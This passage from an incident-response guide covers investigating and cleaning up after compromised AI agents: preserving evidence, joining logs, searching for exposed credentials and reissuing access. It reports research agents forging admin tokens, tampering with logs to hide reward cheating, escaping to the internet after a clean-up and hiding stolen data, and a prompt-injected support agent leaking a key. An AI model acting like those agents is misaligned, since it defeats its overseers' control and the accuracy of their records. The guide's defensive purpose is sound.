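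OpenAI's decision on June 27 to let its test run continue illustrates the risk, although OpenAI didn't do this to gather evidence. Agents already had administrator access to Artifactory, and over the following week they installed scripts that let them run commands on the server. For most companies, the best order is therefore to revoke and suspend together, save the evidence, and then investigate.

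### Official guidance

Most official guidance on incidents and AI agents treats the two separately. Companies can use NIST's guide, SP 800-61, to organize their response to any kind of security incident. Zenity's *AI Incident Response* identifies Revision 3 as the current version.

The OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025) follows NIST's stages in its incident response guide for generative AI: preparation, detection and analysis, containment and recovery, and a review afterward. The guide gives specific advice for attacks on AI systems, supply chains and outside model providers. These categories suit a planted message or a stolen key better than an agent that deletes case notes with no attacker involved. Zenity notes that such a failure may not show up on any infrastructure dashboard, because the servers are working normally.

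On May 1, 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its partners in the US, Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK released *Careful Adoption of Agentic AI Services*. According to a commentary by jcmunera, the guidance recommends keeping agents in environments where they can't write to logs, and holding any log-deletion request for review. The commentary adds that companies need incident plans specifically for agents, because a compromised agent looks different from a compromised employee account.

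Greenblatt (2026), of Redwood Research, reports that the agents in OpenAI's ExploitGym tests tried to tamper with logs as part of an effort to get their cheating accepted. A company reviewing an agent's actions can't rely on a log that the agent was able to edit.

### Evidence to save before it disappears

AI Investigations recommends saving the shortest-lived evidence first. That means the agent's live session and memory, then its local files, then the logs at the model provider and the tool services, and finally anything the agent left elsewhere. For the support agent, the company would need:

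- **Agent memory.** This includes the text the model was working with, its notes from earlier sessions and any database it searches for past information. If someone has deleted the customer's message, the only copy of the planted paragraph may be here.
- **Running processes.** The company should save a list of them, their memory and their network connections. A helper may still be working, and a token in its memory may be the only sign of a credential that an agent created.
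- **Pending jobs.** Queued messages, scheduled tasks and the scheduler's history show what could still happen and when the agent arranged it.
- **Configuration.** Roval AI advises recording the exact version of the model, because a setting such as "latest" may select a different model next week. The agent's instructions, tools and environment variables belong here too.
- **Stored tool results.** An order record may have changed since the agent read it, so the agent's copy shows what it knew at the time.

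NHIMG, a site about software identities, advises saving such evidence before rebuilding the agent's environment. It also recommends comparing the agent with others that used the same plugins or secrets, since they may have the same problem.

The saved copies will contain working credentials, so the company has to keep them where no agent can read them. On July 19, OpenAI's agents in one test run found a signing key, the means to decrypt it, and code for forging tokens, and used them to make themselves administrators again. Earlier agents had left all three in a readable part of Artifactory. AI Investigations also recommends recording a hash of each file and a log of who handled it, so the company can later show that nobody altered the evidence.

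The same playbook advises against asking the agent why it acted as it did, at least at first. The question and answer would add text to the session the company is trying to preserve. A model's explanation may also be wrong, and it can influence what investigators expect to find. They can question a copy of the agent later and check its answers against the logs.

### Three records of the same action

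The company can now reconstruct what happened by joining three kinds of record. The agent's trace contains its prompts, responses and tool calls. It is the best evidence of why the agent made a call, because it includes the text the agent had just read. The services' access logs list the data each request read. Audit logs list what each identity created, changed or deleted.

None of these records is enough alone. The trace won't include anything a thief did with a copy of the credential. An access log may show that the agent read 60 of the manager's emails, but not that it was following an instruction in a customer's message. Audit logs usually record changes, so a thief who only copies data may leave few entries there.

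To join the records, an investigator needs identifiers that appear in more than one of them. The table gives examples from three providers.

| What the identifier tells her | GitHub | Microsoft | AWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which key or token | hashed_token | Unique token identifier | accessKeyId or credentialId |
| Which session | agent_session_id | Session ID | sessionContext |
| Whose rights, and who acted | user and actor_is_agent | User ID, agentType and blueprintId | onBehalfOf and sourceIdentity |

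GitHub's audit log contains a hash of each token rather than the token itself, so people who read the log can't use the token. To find the events associated with a leaked token, an investigator computes the token's SHA-256 hash and searches the log for it, according to GitHub's *About token data in the audit log for an enterprise*. She should compute the hash before anyone destroys the last copy of the token.

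GitHub's *Audit log events for agents* lists fields that show whether an agent performed an action, which person initiated it and which agent session, if any, it came from. If the support company used a GitHub agent to maintain its website, an investigator could trace a changed file to a session and read the prompts that led to the change.

A request number is even more precise, because it identifies one call. GitHub's *Audit log events for your organization* lists a field called "request_id", and the streamed records of Copilot's prompts and responses have one called "github_request_id". Before using these fields to link records, the company should make a harmless request and check that the two numbers match.

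Microsoft puts a unique identifier in every access token that Entra ID issues. An investigator can find a suspicious sign-in, copy the identifier, and search for it in the logs of Exchange Online, SharePoint, Teams and Microsoft Graph. The field has a different name in some of these logs, such as "SignInActivityId" in Graph's. Microsoft provides a sample query that joins Graph's activity log with five sign-in logs, but it covers only the past four days unless the investigator changes the time range.

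Microsoft's session ID links all the tokens that came from one sign-in. The ID is created when a person signs in interactively, so it helps investigators trace an agent that uses access the manager delegated. If the agent signs in as itself, the investigator may have to list its tokens one by one. Microsoft also warns that agents' sign-ins can appear in any of four types of sign-in log, depending on whose permissions the agents use.

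On AWS, an agent can be hard to trace because it may assume one role and then use that role to assume another. AWS's *CloudTrail userIdentity element* describes a field called "sourceIdentity" that preserves the original identity through such a chain, but only if an administrator has set it up beforehand. Another field, "accessKeyId", gives the key that signed the request, but AWS sometimes omits it or leaves it empty for security reasons.

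If no identifier is available, the investigator can compare times and contents. This is weaker evidence, because several helpers may read similar orders in the same second.

### What a mismatch suggests

Suppose the email service logged 40 invoices that the agent's trace doesn't contain. A thief may have used the key, or another program may share it. The trace may also be incomplete. GitHub, for example, cuts off the body of a streamed record to keep it under 1 MB and marks the record as truncated. A reviewer can often tell which happened from the network address and the time.

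Conversely, the trace may show a tool call that no service recorded. The call may have failed before it reached the service, or the service may not log that kind of request. If the agent could edit its own trace, the entry could also be false.

A change in the audit log with no request near it often comes from a scheduled job or a queued message. The investigator has to look further back for the call that created the job or message. Microsoft notes that its Exchange logs may lack the linking identifiers for background processes and for entries that combine several events, so she may have to find that call without them.

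Even when the records match, a tool call may have had no effect. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee who helped write its technical report, as saying that the agent made every destructive cloud request with the setting "DryRun=True", which tells the cloud service to simulate an action without carrying it out. An investigator who searched only for the names of deletion commands would have counted deletions that never happened.

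### How Hugging Face reconstructed the intrusion

When Hugging Face did this kind of review, its technical timeline covered about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 groups. At one minute per entry, an analyst would need about 290 hours to read every action, or about 105 hours to read one from each group. skybrian's *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* quotes the company's conclusion that reconstructing the actions by hand was impractical.

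A victim doesn't normally have the agent's trace, but Hugging Face was lucky. While stopping the attack, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the third party's server they had worked from. According to the company's summary, which Schneier reproduces, investigators matched these logs to the commands the agents had run, then compared the commands with Hugging Face's own records from its dataset-processing servers and its programming interface.

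Much of the material was unreadable at first because the agents had split their data into pieces, compressed it, and scrambled it with a key. According to noze, a simple scan of the logs found only 25% of the exposed secrets that investigators recovered after reproducing the key. If the company had rotated only the credentials from the simple scan, it would have left three out of four unchanged. The scan may have missed an even larger share, because Hugging Face could decode most but not all of the scrambled data, and neither count includes secrets in the rest.

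Hugging Face used AI agents to analyze the logs, rebuild the timeline, list the credentials the intruder had touched, and separate real damage from decoy activity. The company says this took hours instead of days.

Hugging Face first tried leading models from commercial providers, but their safety filters blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands. noze says the models were Claude Opus and Fable, and that they treated analyzing an attack the same way as launching one. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Because it ran the model on its own servers, the stolen credentials in the logs didn't leave the company. Both Hugging Face and SANS recommend that other companies choose and test such a model before they need it.

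Investigators should also check AI analysis by comparing the most important entries with the original logs. SANS reports that the logs were full of the agents' commentary and of test code that looked like malicious software, either of which could mislead a model or a person. In this case, OpenAI's evidence supports the central finding. The credentials matched, and Hugging Face had independently found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the outside storage account that OpenAI was investigating.

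### A worked review

The support company's review is much smaller. At 10:03 on December 1, 2026, a customer asks about an invoice she doesn't recognize. The operator disables the agent and deletes the email key at 10:05. The investigator finds a planted paragraph in a message that arrived at 09:12, so she starts there. After joining the records, she has ten entries.

| Time | What happened | Where it appears | Data or change | Finding |
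|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:14 | The agent read a customer's message | Trace, mailbox log | 1 email read | Authorized |
| 09:15 | The agent looked up the customer's order | Trace, order log | 1 order read | Authorized |
| 09:16 | The agent read the manager's recent mail | Trace, mailbox log | 60 emails read | Unauthorized |
| 09:18 | The agent sent some of it to an outside address | Trace, email service log | 12 emails disclosed | Unauthorized |
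| 09:21 | The agent replied to the customer | Trace, email service log | 1 reply sent, with the email key in it | Unauthorized |
| 09:40 | Someone sent invoices using the email key | Email service log | 40 emails sent | Unauthorized |
| 09:48 | A helper summarized orders for the manager | Trace, order log | 30 orders read | Authorized |
| 09:55 | The agent deleted case notes | Trace, storage audit log | 6 notes deleted | Undecided |
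| 10:04 | The agent scheduled refund notices | Trace, email service log | 300 emails due at 10:30 | Undecided |
| 10:06 | The payment provider accepted a refund from a helper | Payment log | $400 paid | Undecided |

The services accepted all ten requests, so a credential allowing an action is not enough to make it "authorized". The investigator also asks whether someone entitled to decide wanted that particular action. The agent was doing its job when it read the customer's message, even though the message contained the planted paragraph. But the trace shows that the agent was following that paragraph when it read the manager's mail two minutes later, so that action was unauthorized.

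The reply at 09:21 looks like hundreds of others in the email service's log, and only its contents show that it sent the key outside the company. The invoices at 09:40 are missing from the trace and came from an unfamiliar network address. The investigator concludes that someone manipulated the agent and that a thief then used its key.

She reviews the refund notices next because she has less than half an hour to decide about them. The manager had asked the agent to notify customers whose orders were canceled, but the agent chose the recipients after reading the planted paragraph. The company puts the notices on hold while she compares the 300 names with the canceled orders.

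The other two undecided entries can wait a little longer. An employee had asked the agent to remove duplicate notes, so the investigator compares the six deleted notes in the backup with those that remain. For the refund, she has no trace from the helper because its process ended before anyone saved its memory, so she asks the payment team whether anyone approved the $400. If nobody did, she changes the finding to unauthorized.

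If she had started her review at the flag, at 10:03, she would have seen only the last two entries and missed all four unauthorized ones. Searching only for the email key would have found four entries but missed the 60 emails, which may contain passwords that the company also has to revoke.

### Shared credentials and missing records

The investigator could tell the thief from the agent because she had a trace and a network address. When many agents share a credential, she may have neither. Many of OpenAI's research agents shared an Artifactory credential by design, and Greenblatt reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board there. If a log contains only the credential, she can't tell from it which agent wrote a message. A separate credential for each agent would solve this, but the company has to issue them before the incident.

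Logs also expire. GitHub's view of agent activity covers 180 days, but a stolen key may have been public for years. Some logs exist only if the company has asked for them, such as the Graph activity logs that Microsoft sends to a customer's own storage. If the records don't reach back to the earliest possible compromise, the company should treat the missing period as unresolved and assume an intruder could have read anything the credential gave access to.

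Even a log that looks complete may not show everything, so finding no bulk copying in the reviewed logs doesn't prove that no data left. Dubach makes this point about Hugging Face's findings in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. OpenAI describes how agents downloaded a private 16 MB archive, encrypted it, split it into five parts and uploaded them to a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site. A search for unusually large transfers to unknown addresses could easily miss that.

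The published accounts also differ on what the agents changed. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorized commits, branches or workflow changes in its code. OpenAI reports that agents modified a private repository, opened a draft pull request and triggered an automated job, and that the branch no longer exists. Both could be right if Hugging Face was describing what remained afterward. An investigator won't find a deleted branch by examining only the current state of a repository, so she also needs the audit log.

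A company that finds no sign of misuse should report which logs it searched and for which dates, instead of stating that nothing happened. It can strengthen this finding by sending a harmless request of the kind it searched for and checking that the log records it. If the test request doesn't appear, the absence of an intruder's requests is very weak evidence that none were made.

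## Following the compromise outward and restoring service

The support company has deleted the leaked email key and disabled the agent, but the manager's emails may contain other passwords and keys. A thief who has one of those doesn't need the email key any more. The company has to find every credential the compromise could have exposed, then every further credential those could have given access to, and so on.

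### The outward search

The search works through a list, which starts with the flagged credential:

```
to_check = [flagged credential]
seen     = [flagged credential]

while to_check is not empty:
    c = take the next item from to_check
    revoke c
    review what anyone did with c
    for each item x among:
        the secrets that c could read,
        the tokens that anyone issued with c,
        the accounts, keys and grants that anyone created with c:
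            if x is not in seen:
                add x to to_check and to seen
```

The second list prevents the search from looping when two credentials can each be used to read the other. The search handles each credential only once, so it must end, provided the company has first blocked the creation of new ones.

Each new item needs its own review, starting from the moment somebody could first have read or used it. A credential's permissions show which secrets it could read, and the issuer's logs show the tokens and accounts that came from it. If the flagged item is a signing key, nobody can list all the tokens a thief made with it, so the issuer has to replace the key.

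Access tokens that agents obtained can be the most important things reviewers find. According to OpenAI, agents in the July 2026 incident obtained access tokens on July 9 that were valid for a year. Revoking only the credentials that the company had given the agents might have left these tokens working until July 2027.

The list can also grow quickly. When agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI storage service on July 19, each secret became an item to check. A company with a list that long should start with the credentials that can create or read others, since these can add more items.

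### Two rounds at the support company

The investigator starts with the email key. She knows that the agent was following a planted paragraph when it leaked the key, so she adds the agent's other two credentials, the mailbox grant and the service principal. In the first round she checks all three:

- **Email key:** The email account has a second key that nobody at the company made. The service records account changes in a separate log, which her first review didn't cover. It shows that the thief used the leaked key to create the second one at 09:43, so deleting the first at 10:05 didn't stop him.
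- **Mailbox grant:** The 60 emails that the agent read contain five passwords and keys. Two of them are in the 12 emails that the agent sent to an outside address.
- **Service principal:** The agent has issued six helper tokens since the planted message arrived at 09:12. They expire by 10:20 at the latest, but she still has to review their use.

That makes 12 new items for the second round. Nobody has used the second email key, and the helper tokens could not read any secrets. Four of the five secrets from the mailbox show no unusual use. The fifth, the password for a delivery firm's customer portal, was in one of the disclosed emails. The firm's log shows a sign-in at 09:52 from the network address that sent the fraudulent invoices. The thief created a user account on the portal and opened a page that displays two API keys.

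| Round | Items checked | New items found |
|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 12 |
| Second | 12 | 3 |
| Third | 3 | 0 |

The company's investigation grew from one flagged key to 18 items. If the investigator had stopped after changing the portal password, the thief could have come back through his own account or either API key. She needed the delivery firm's help because only the firm could search its log and disable the account.

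### Rotations that missed something

An attack on Trivy, an open-source program that checks software for security flaws, shows what can happen when a company ends its response too early. Aqua Security, the company behind Trivy, describes the attack in *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026). In late February 2026, attackers took a privileged access token from Trivy's automated build system. The Trivy team rotated credentials on March 1 but missed some. On March 19, the attackers used credentials that still worked to publish a version of Trivy that stole secrets from the computers it ran on.

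The team contained this attack in about three hours. Three days later, the attackers published two more malicious versions and made some of Aqua's internal repositories public, so they had regained access or never lost it.

The March 1 rotation was also flawed because the team didn't revoke all the credentials at once, according to *Trivy ecosystem supply chain briefly compromised* (2026), an entry in OSV, a database of open-source vulnerabilities. OSV says an attacker with a token that still worked may have used it to read the new secrets as they replaced the old ones.

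Installing new credentials before deleting the old ones can expose the new ones, because an unrevoked credential may be able to read them. Any replacement exposed this way belongs on the search list. To prevent this, the company can store replacements where none of the old credentials has access, or revoke all the old ones first and accept an outage.

Missing a single credential can leave attackers with access. On May 11, 2026, malicious code leaked credentials from the build servers of Grafana Labs, which makes monitoring software. The company quickly rotated a significant number of GitHub tokens but missed one. According to its *Post-incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* (2026), it believed the rotation was complete based on the data it had at the time. Three days after the leak, attackers used the missed token to copy all of the company's repositories, then demanded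 a ransom, which the company didn't pay.

The cause of the compromise of Microsoft's GitHub repositories is less certain. On June 5, 2026, 73 of them went offline after an attack with Miasma, a worm that steals credentials. TechRadar's *Microsoft disables over 70 GitHub repos after hackers compromised them* (2026) reports an allegation that the attacker used secrets that had been stolen in May and that Microsoft had not replaced. Security researcher Paul McCarty argued that whoever had those credentials "plausibly never fully lost them", as The Hacker News (2026) reported. His evidence is that the same repository was at the root of the May compromise and at the center of the June one.

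That is suggestive, but StepSecurity, a security company, considers three explanations for the second use of the same contributor's account:

- The contributor's credentials were still valid after the May attack. Microsoft would then need to finish the rotation.
- The worm stole new tokens from the contributor, for example when the contributor opened an infected repository in an AI coding tool. A further rotation would fail in the same way unless someone first cleaned the contributor's computer.
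- The attacker used another contributor's token and put a false name on the change. The search would then have to start with a different account.

In a statement quoted by TechRadar, Microsoft said it had temporarily removed some repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content". The figure of 73 is therefore a count of repositories taken offline, and the attacker may have changed fewer. StepSecurity reports that GitHub's automated abuse detection disabled all 73 in 105 seconds.

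### How far to rotate

A company can replace only the secrets it can show someone read, or every secret the compromised credential gave access to. Suppose the mailbox log shows that the manager's mailbox contains another 25 passwords and keys in emails the agent never opened. If the log records every read and covers the whole period, the company can reasonably leave those 25 alone. If the log has gaps, the company can't tell a secret that nobody read from one that was stolen without leaving a record.

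On companies' own build servers, the malicious Trivy code searched more than 50 places where software commonly keeps secrets, then ran the normal scan so that users would notice nothing. Aqua Security therefore tells anyone who may have run it to treat every secret the code could reach as exposed.

Hugging Face combined the two approaches in July 2026. It started with the credentials it knew were affected, then rotated others as a precaution. The wider rotation seems justified because Hugging Face could not decode all of the agents' data.

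A rough calculation can help with the remaining cases. Replacing a secret is worthwhile if

*p* × *h* > *c*

where *p* is the probability that someone copied it, *h* is the harm a thief could do with it, and *c* is the cost of replacing it, including the risk of an outage. If there is a 2% chance that a thief has a key that could cause $50,000 of harm, the expected loss is $1,000. The company should replace the key if that costs $200. For a test system where a thief could do only $500 of harm, the expected loss is $10, and the key can wait for its next routine rotation. These probabilities are guesses, so the calculation is most useful when the two sides are far apart.

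Even a planned rotation can cause a serious outage. *Cloudflare incident on March 21, 2025* (Jones, 2025) describes a routine credential rotation for R2, Cloudflare's storage service. Engineers created new credentials but accidentally installed them in a development version of the service. They then deleted the old ones, which the live version still needed. For 67 minutes, every attempt to write data to R2 failed, as did about 35% of attempts to read it.

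The deletion took time to reach the storage systems, so the failure began about an hour later and engineers didn't immediately connect the two. At one point they installed another set of credentials in the same wrong place. Cloudflare now records the last few characters of R2's current credential ID, and staff must confirm that they match the new credential before deleting the old one.

Each replacement in a wide rotation carries this risk. If each had a 1% chance of causing an outage, a company that replaced 300 secrets should expect about three outages. Some replacements always interrupt service. For example, resetting an OAuth application's secret causes a temporary outage, according to Google Cloud.

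Companies can limit both risks by working in stages. GitHub detected a breach of its internal repositories on May 19, 2026, and rotated critical secrets the same day, according to Sophos' *GitHub internal repositories breached*. Grafana Labs confirmed its compromise on May 16 and in under two hours had dealt with all the credentials it knew were affected. It took another 28 hours to rotate or suspend everything else the attackers might have reached. The first stage has to be fast, but the second leaves some time to check what each program is using.

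### OpenAI's clean-ups in July 2026

OpenAI had to clean up its research systems twice. After revoking the agents' credentials and taking Artifactory offline on July 5, it stopped giving new research workloads the credential they had all shared and blocked the path that agents had used to become administrators. A rebuilt server was running by 01:16 UTC on July 6. Shortly before 13:00 that day, three attempts to reach outside addresses through it failed.

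Those failures were weak evidence that the agents could no longer get out. At 00:06 on July 8, less than 47 hours after the rebuild, agents reached the public internet by another route. In the clean-up, OpenAI had dealt with the credentials and paths it knew about, but the agents still had similar tasks to complete and access to Artifactory.

OpenAI later found that the tasks were part of the cause. ExploitGym had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An agent that can't solve its task may keep looking for other ways to get the answer, even after its operator revokes a credential.

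On July 13, agents stole the rebuilt server's signing key. OpenAI didn't detect this at the time, so nobody replaced the key or searched for copies. On July 19, agents running on a different model used leftover signing material to make a new administrator token, and Artifactory accepted it. As OpenAI points out, agents that can make new administrator credentials at any time don't need to maintain a hidden foothold. A responder who looked only for suspicious accounts or programs could have found nothing and concluded that the intruder had left.

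A search for how far a compromise has spread has to cover the places where agents save things for later, such as caches, shared folders and outside accounts. A key still needs to be replaced after its saved copies are deleted, because someone may have made others.

OpenAI's second clean-up was much broader. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created and disabled 311 Artifactory repositories that agents had used for messages. They also began rebuilding the affected servers, database and storage. OpenAI blocked the research environment's access to Artifactory and later removed the service from that environment entirely, so the agents lost their connection to Artifactory as well as the credentials.

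It also stopped the agents. By July 23, staff had reported that all workloads using the family of research models behind the intrusion had shut down. On July 29, they found one more version of the model still running and stopped it too. A company that disables an agent should check for forgotten copies, which may have the same access and the same reason to misuse it.

### Repairing what the agent changed

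Now that the credentials are under control, the company can repair the unauthorized effects. The investigator has settled the entries she had left undecided. Two of the six deleted case notes weren't duplicates, nobody had approved the $400 refund, and nine of the 300 customers due refund notices hadn't canceled an order. The company removes those nine names and sends the other notices.

| Type of effect | At the support company | What the company can do |
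|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Two case notes deleted by mistake | Restore them from the backup |
| Correctable by a new action | A $400 refund that nobody approved | Ask the customer or the payment provider to return the money |
| Permanent | 12 emails disclosed and 40 fraudulent invoices sent | Warn the people affected and replace the disclosed secrets |

Even a reversible change takes some care to undo. If the company restored all of its storage to its state at 09:00, it would lose the notes employees have written since. An older backup could also bring back a key or account that the company has just removed. Restoring only the two notes avoids both problems.

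A correction is a new action with its own effects. If the agent's helper issued the refund by mistake, the customer may already have spent the money. Someone with authority over payments should decide whether to ask for it back, and the agent under investigation shouldn't carry out that decision.

An incident often has both reversible and permanent effects. The attackers redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of one Trivy component to malicious code. The Trivy team could point the labels back to safe code, but it couldn't recover secrets that users' computers had already sent out. The attackers had also copied the author, date and description of each original version, so anyone repairing such a change should compare the code with a trusted copy.

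Within a day of confirming the compromise, Grafana Labs reverted all code changes made by the accounts the attackers had used, but it couldn't recall the copied repositories. The company wrote in its summary that the attackers didn't alter its codebase, although its timeline lists malicious changes. Outside investigators from Mandiant reported more narrowly that they found no evidence of tampering in the company's public code or in production code delivered to users. That finding is compatible with the timeline and more useful to customers.

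The company also has to deal with anything the intruder added, such as the account at the delivery firm. Google Cloud says customers can delete unauthorized resources immediately or isolate them for further analysis. Deletion is better for something that could still do harm if the isolation failed, but an isolated server or account may show what the intruder planned to do next.

### Letting the agent work again

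Keeping everything offline until the last check is finished can disrupt the work of people outside the organization. When the 73 Microsoft repositories went offline, other developers' automated builds failed because they used a component from one of them. Microsoft later restored all 73, according to Windows Report's *Microsoft Restores 73 GitHub Repositories After Security Incident Linked to Miasma Attack*.

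Grafana Labs froze all non-critical code changes on May 18 and began lifting the freeze on May 26. Each repository could reopen only after staff had fully reviewed it and switched it to short-lived credentials with narrow permissions. OpenAI also decides case by case which research workloads can resume, and didn't automatically clear even its lower-risk security tests. Reopening in parts lets a company restore the most important or least risky work first.

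Before the support agent returns, the company has to remove the planted message from the mailbox and from the agent's memory. It should then require five things:

1. **A new identity.** The company creates a new service principal and leaves the old one disabled, in case someone gave the old one a role or credential that the investigator missed. Any later attempt to use the old identity is then a clear warning, because no legitimate program should be using it.
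2. **Narrower scope.** The agent gets access to a shared support mailbox instead of the manager's. It can send email only to customers with an open case, through a broker that keeps the key out of its reach. The new key can't create other keys, and the agent can no longer delete case notes.
3. **An expiry date.** The agent's permissions end on a fixed day, such as January 31, 2027, unless somebody renews them. This is separate from the lifetime of its tokens, which it can replace every few minutes until then.
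4. **Proof that services refuse the old credentials.** Staff try each old credential with a harmless request at every service that accepted it, after waiting for the revocation to spread. They then send the same request with a valid credential. If that works, the service probably refused the first request because of the credential, and not because of a mistyped address or a network fault. For tokens that nobody has a copy of, they have to rely on the issuer's records.
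5. **A named owner.** One person approves the agent's permissions, receives its alerts and has the authority to stop it at any hour. The same person decides whether to renew its access. If she leaves the company, the access ends unless someone else agrees to take over.
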